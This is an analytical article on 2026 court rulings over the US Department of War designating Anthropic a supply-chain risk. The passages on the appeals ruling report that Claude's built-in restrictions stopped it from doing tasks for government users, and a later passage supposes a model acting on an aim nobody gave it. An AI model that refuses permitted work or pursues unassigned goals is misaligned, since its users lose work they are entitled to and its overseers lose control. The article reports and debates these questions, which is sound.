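In the August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. The department had warned in its memo of a "black box controlled by a hostile party". But Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department is running it, and can't see what staff ask it. The department and its cloud suppliers also test each model before approving it for use.

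By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it didn't trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. For example, the day after the designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

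The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, took the opposite view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2-1 majority that the department had ample support for seeing a national-security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. The majority found no retaliation. In its view, the department acted because Anthropic refused to accept an essential contract term.

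The majority read the statute as covering what Anthropic did, even without bad motives. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

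Ignoring intent makes sense when the possible threat is a model, but a company can explain its reasons and put them in a contract. If a security approach ignores those reasons too, it puts an open refusal in the same category as a hidden backdoor. Training that the developer regards as a safety measure then becomes a threat to availability for the customer.

The department still has a serious case, because a commander can't plan an operation around software that may decline to take part. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer raised the prospect of "new red lines". An army would have similar doubts about a human contractor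 who reserved the right to refuse certain missions.

Those doubts are a good reason to buy a different model, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to brand the company a national security risk. Katsas also raised the model's unpredictability at the hearing, but every supplier's model is unpredictable. A consistent response would apply the same tests and limits to all of them, as Nadella advises companies to do.

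Part of Anthropic's argument was about unpredictability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also thought that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic had moral objections too. Still, a supplier will be slower to disclose a model's weaknesses if a customer may treat the limits it proposes as manipulation.

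Neither law clearly covers a model that acts on an aim nobody gave it. The 2018 Act requires a "person" who might manipulate the product, and section 3252 requires an adversary. An official who distrusts a model therefore has to make a case against somebody, and the developer is the most obvious candidate.

Still, the case is limited evidence against treating models as insider risks. The dispute was over a contract, and the department could have used the same laws even if nobody had compared a model to a disloyal employee. A company can also limit what its agents do without accusing their developer of anything.

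After losing in California, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the legislative record points to different threats.

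Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Unless the full court intervenes, the 2018 Act lets the department exclude a supplier over limits the supplier has openly built into its model.
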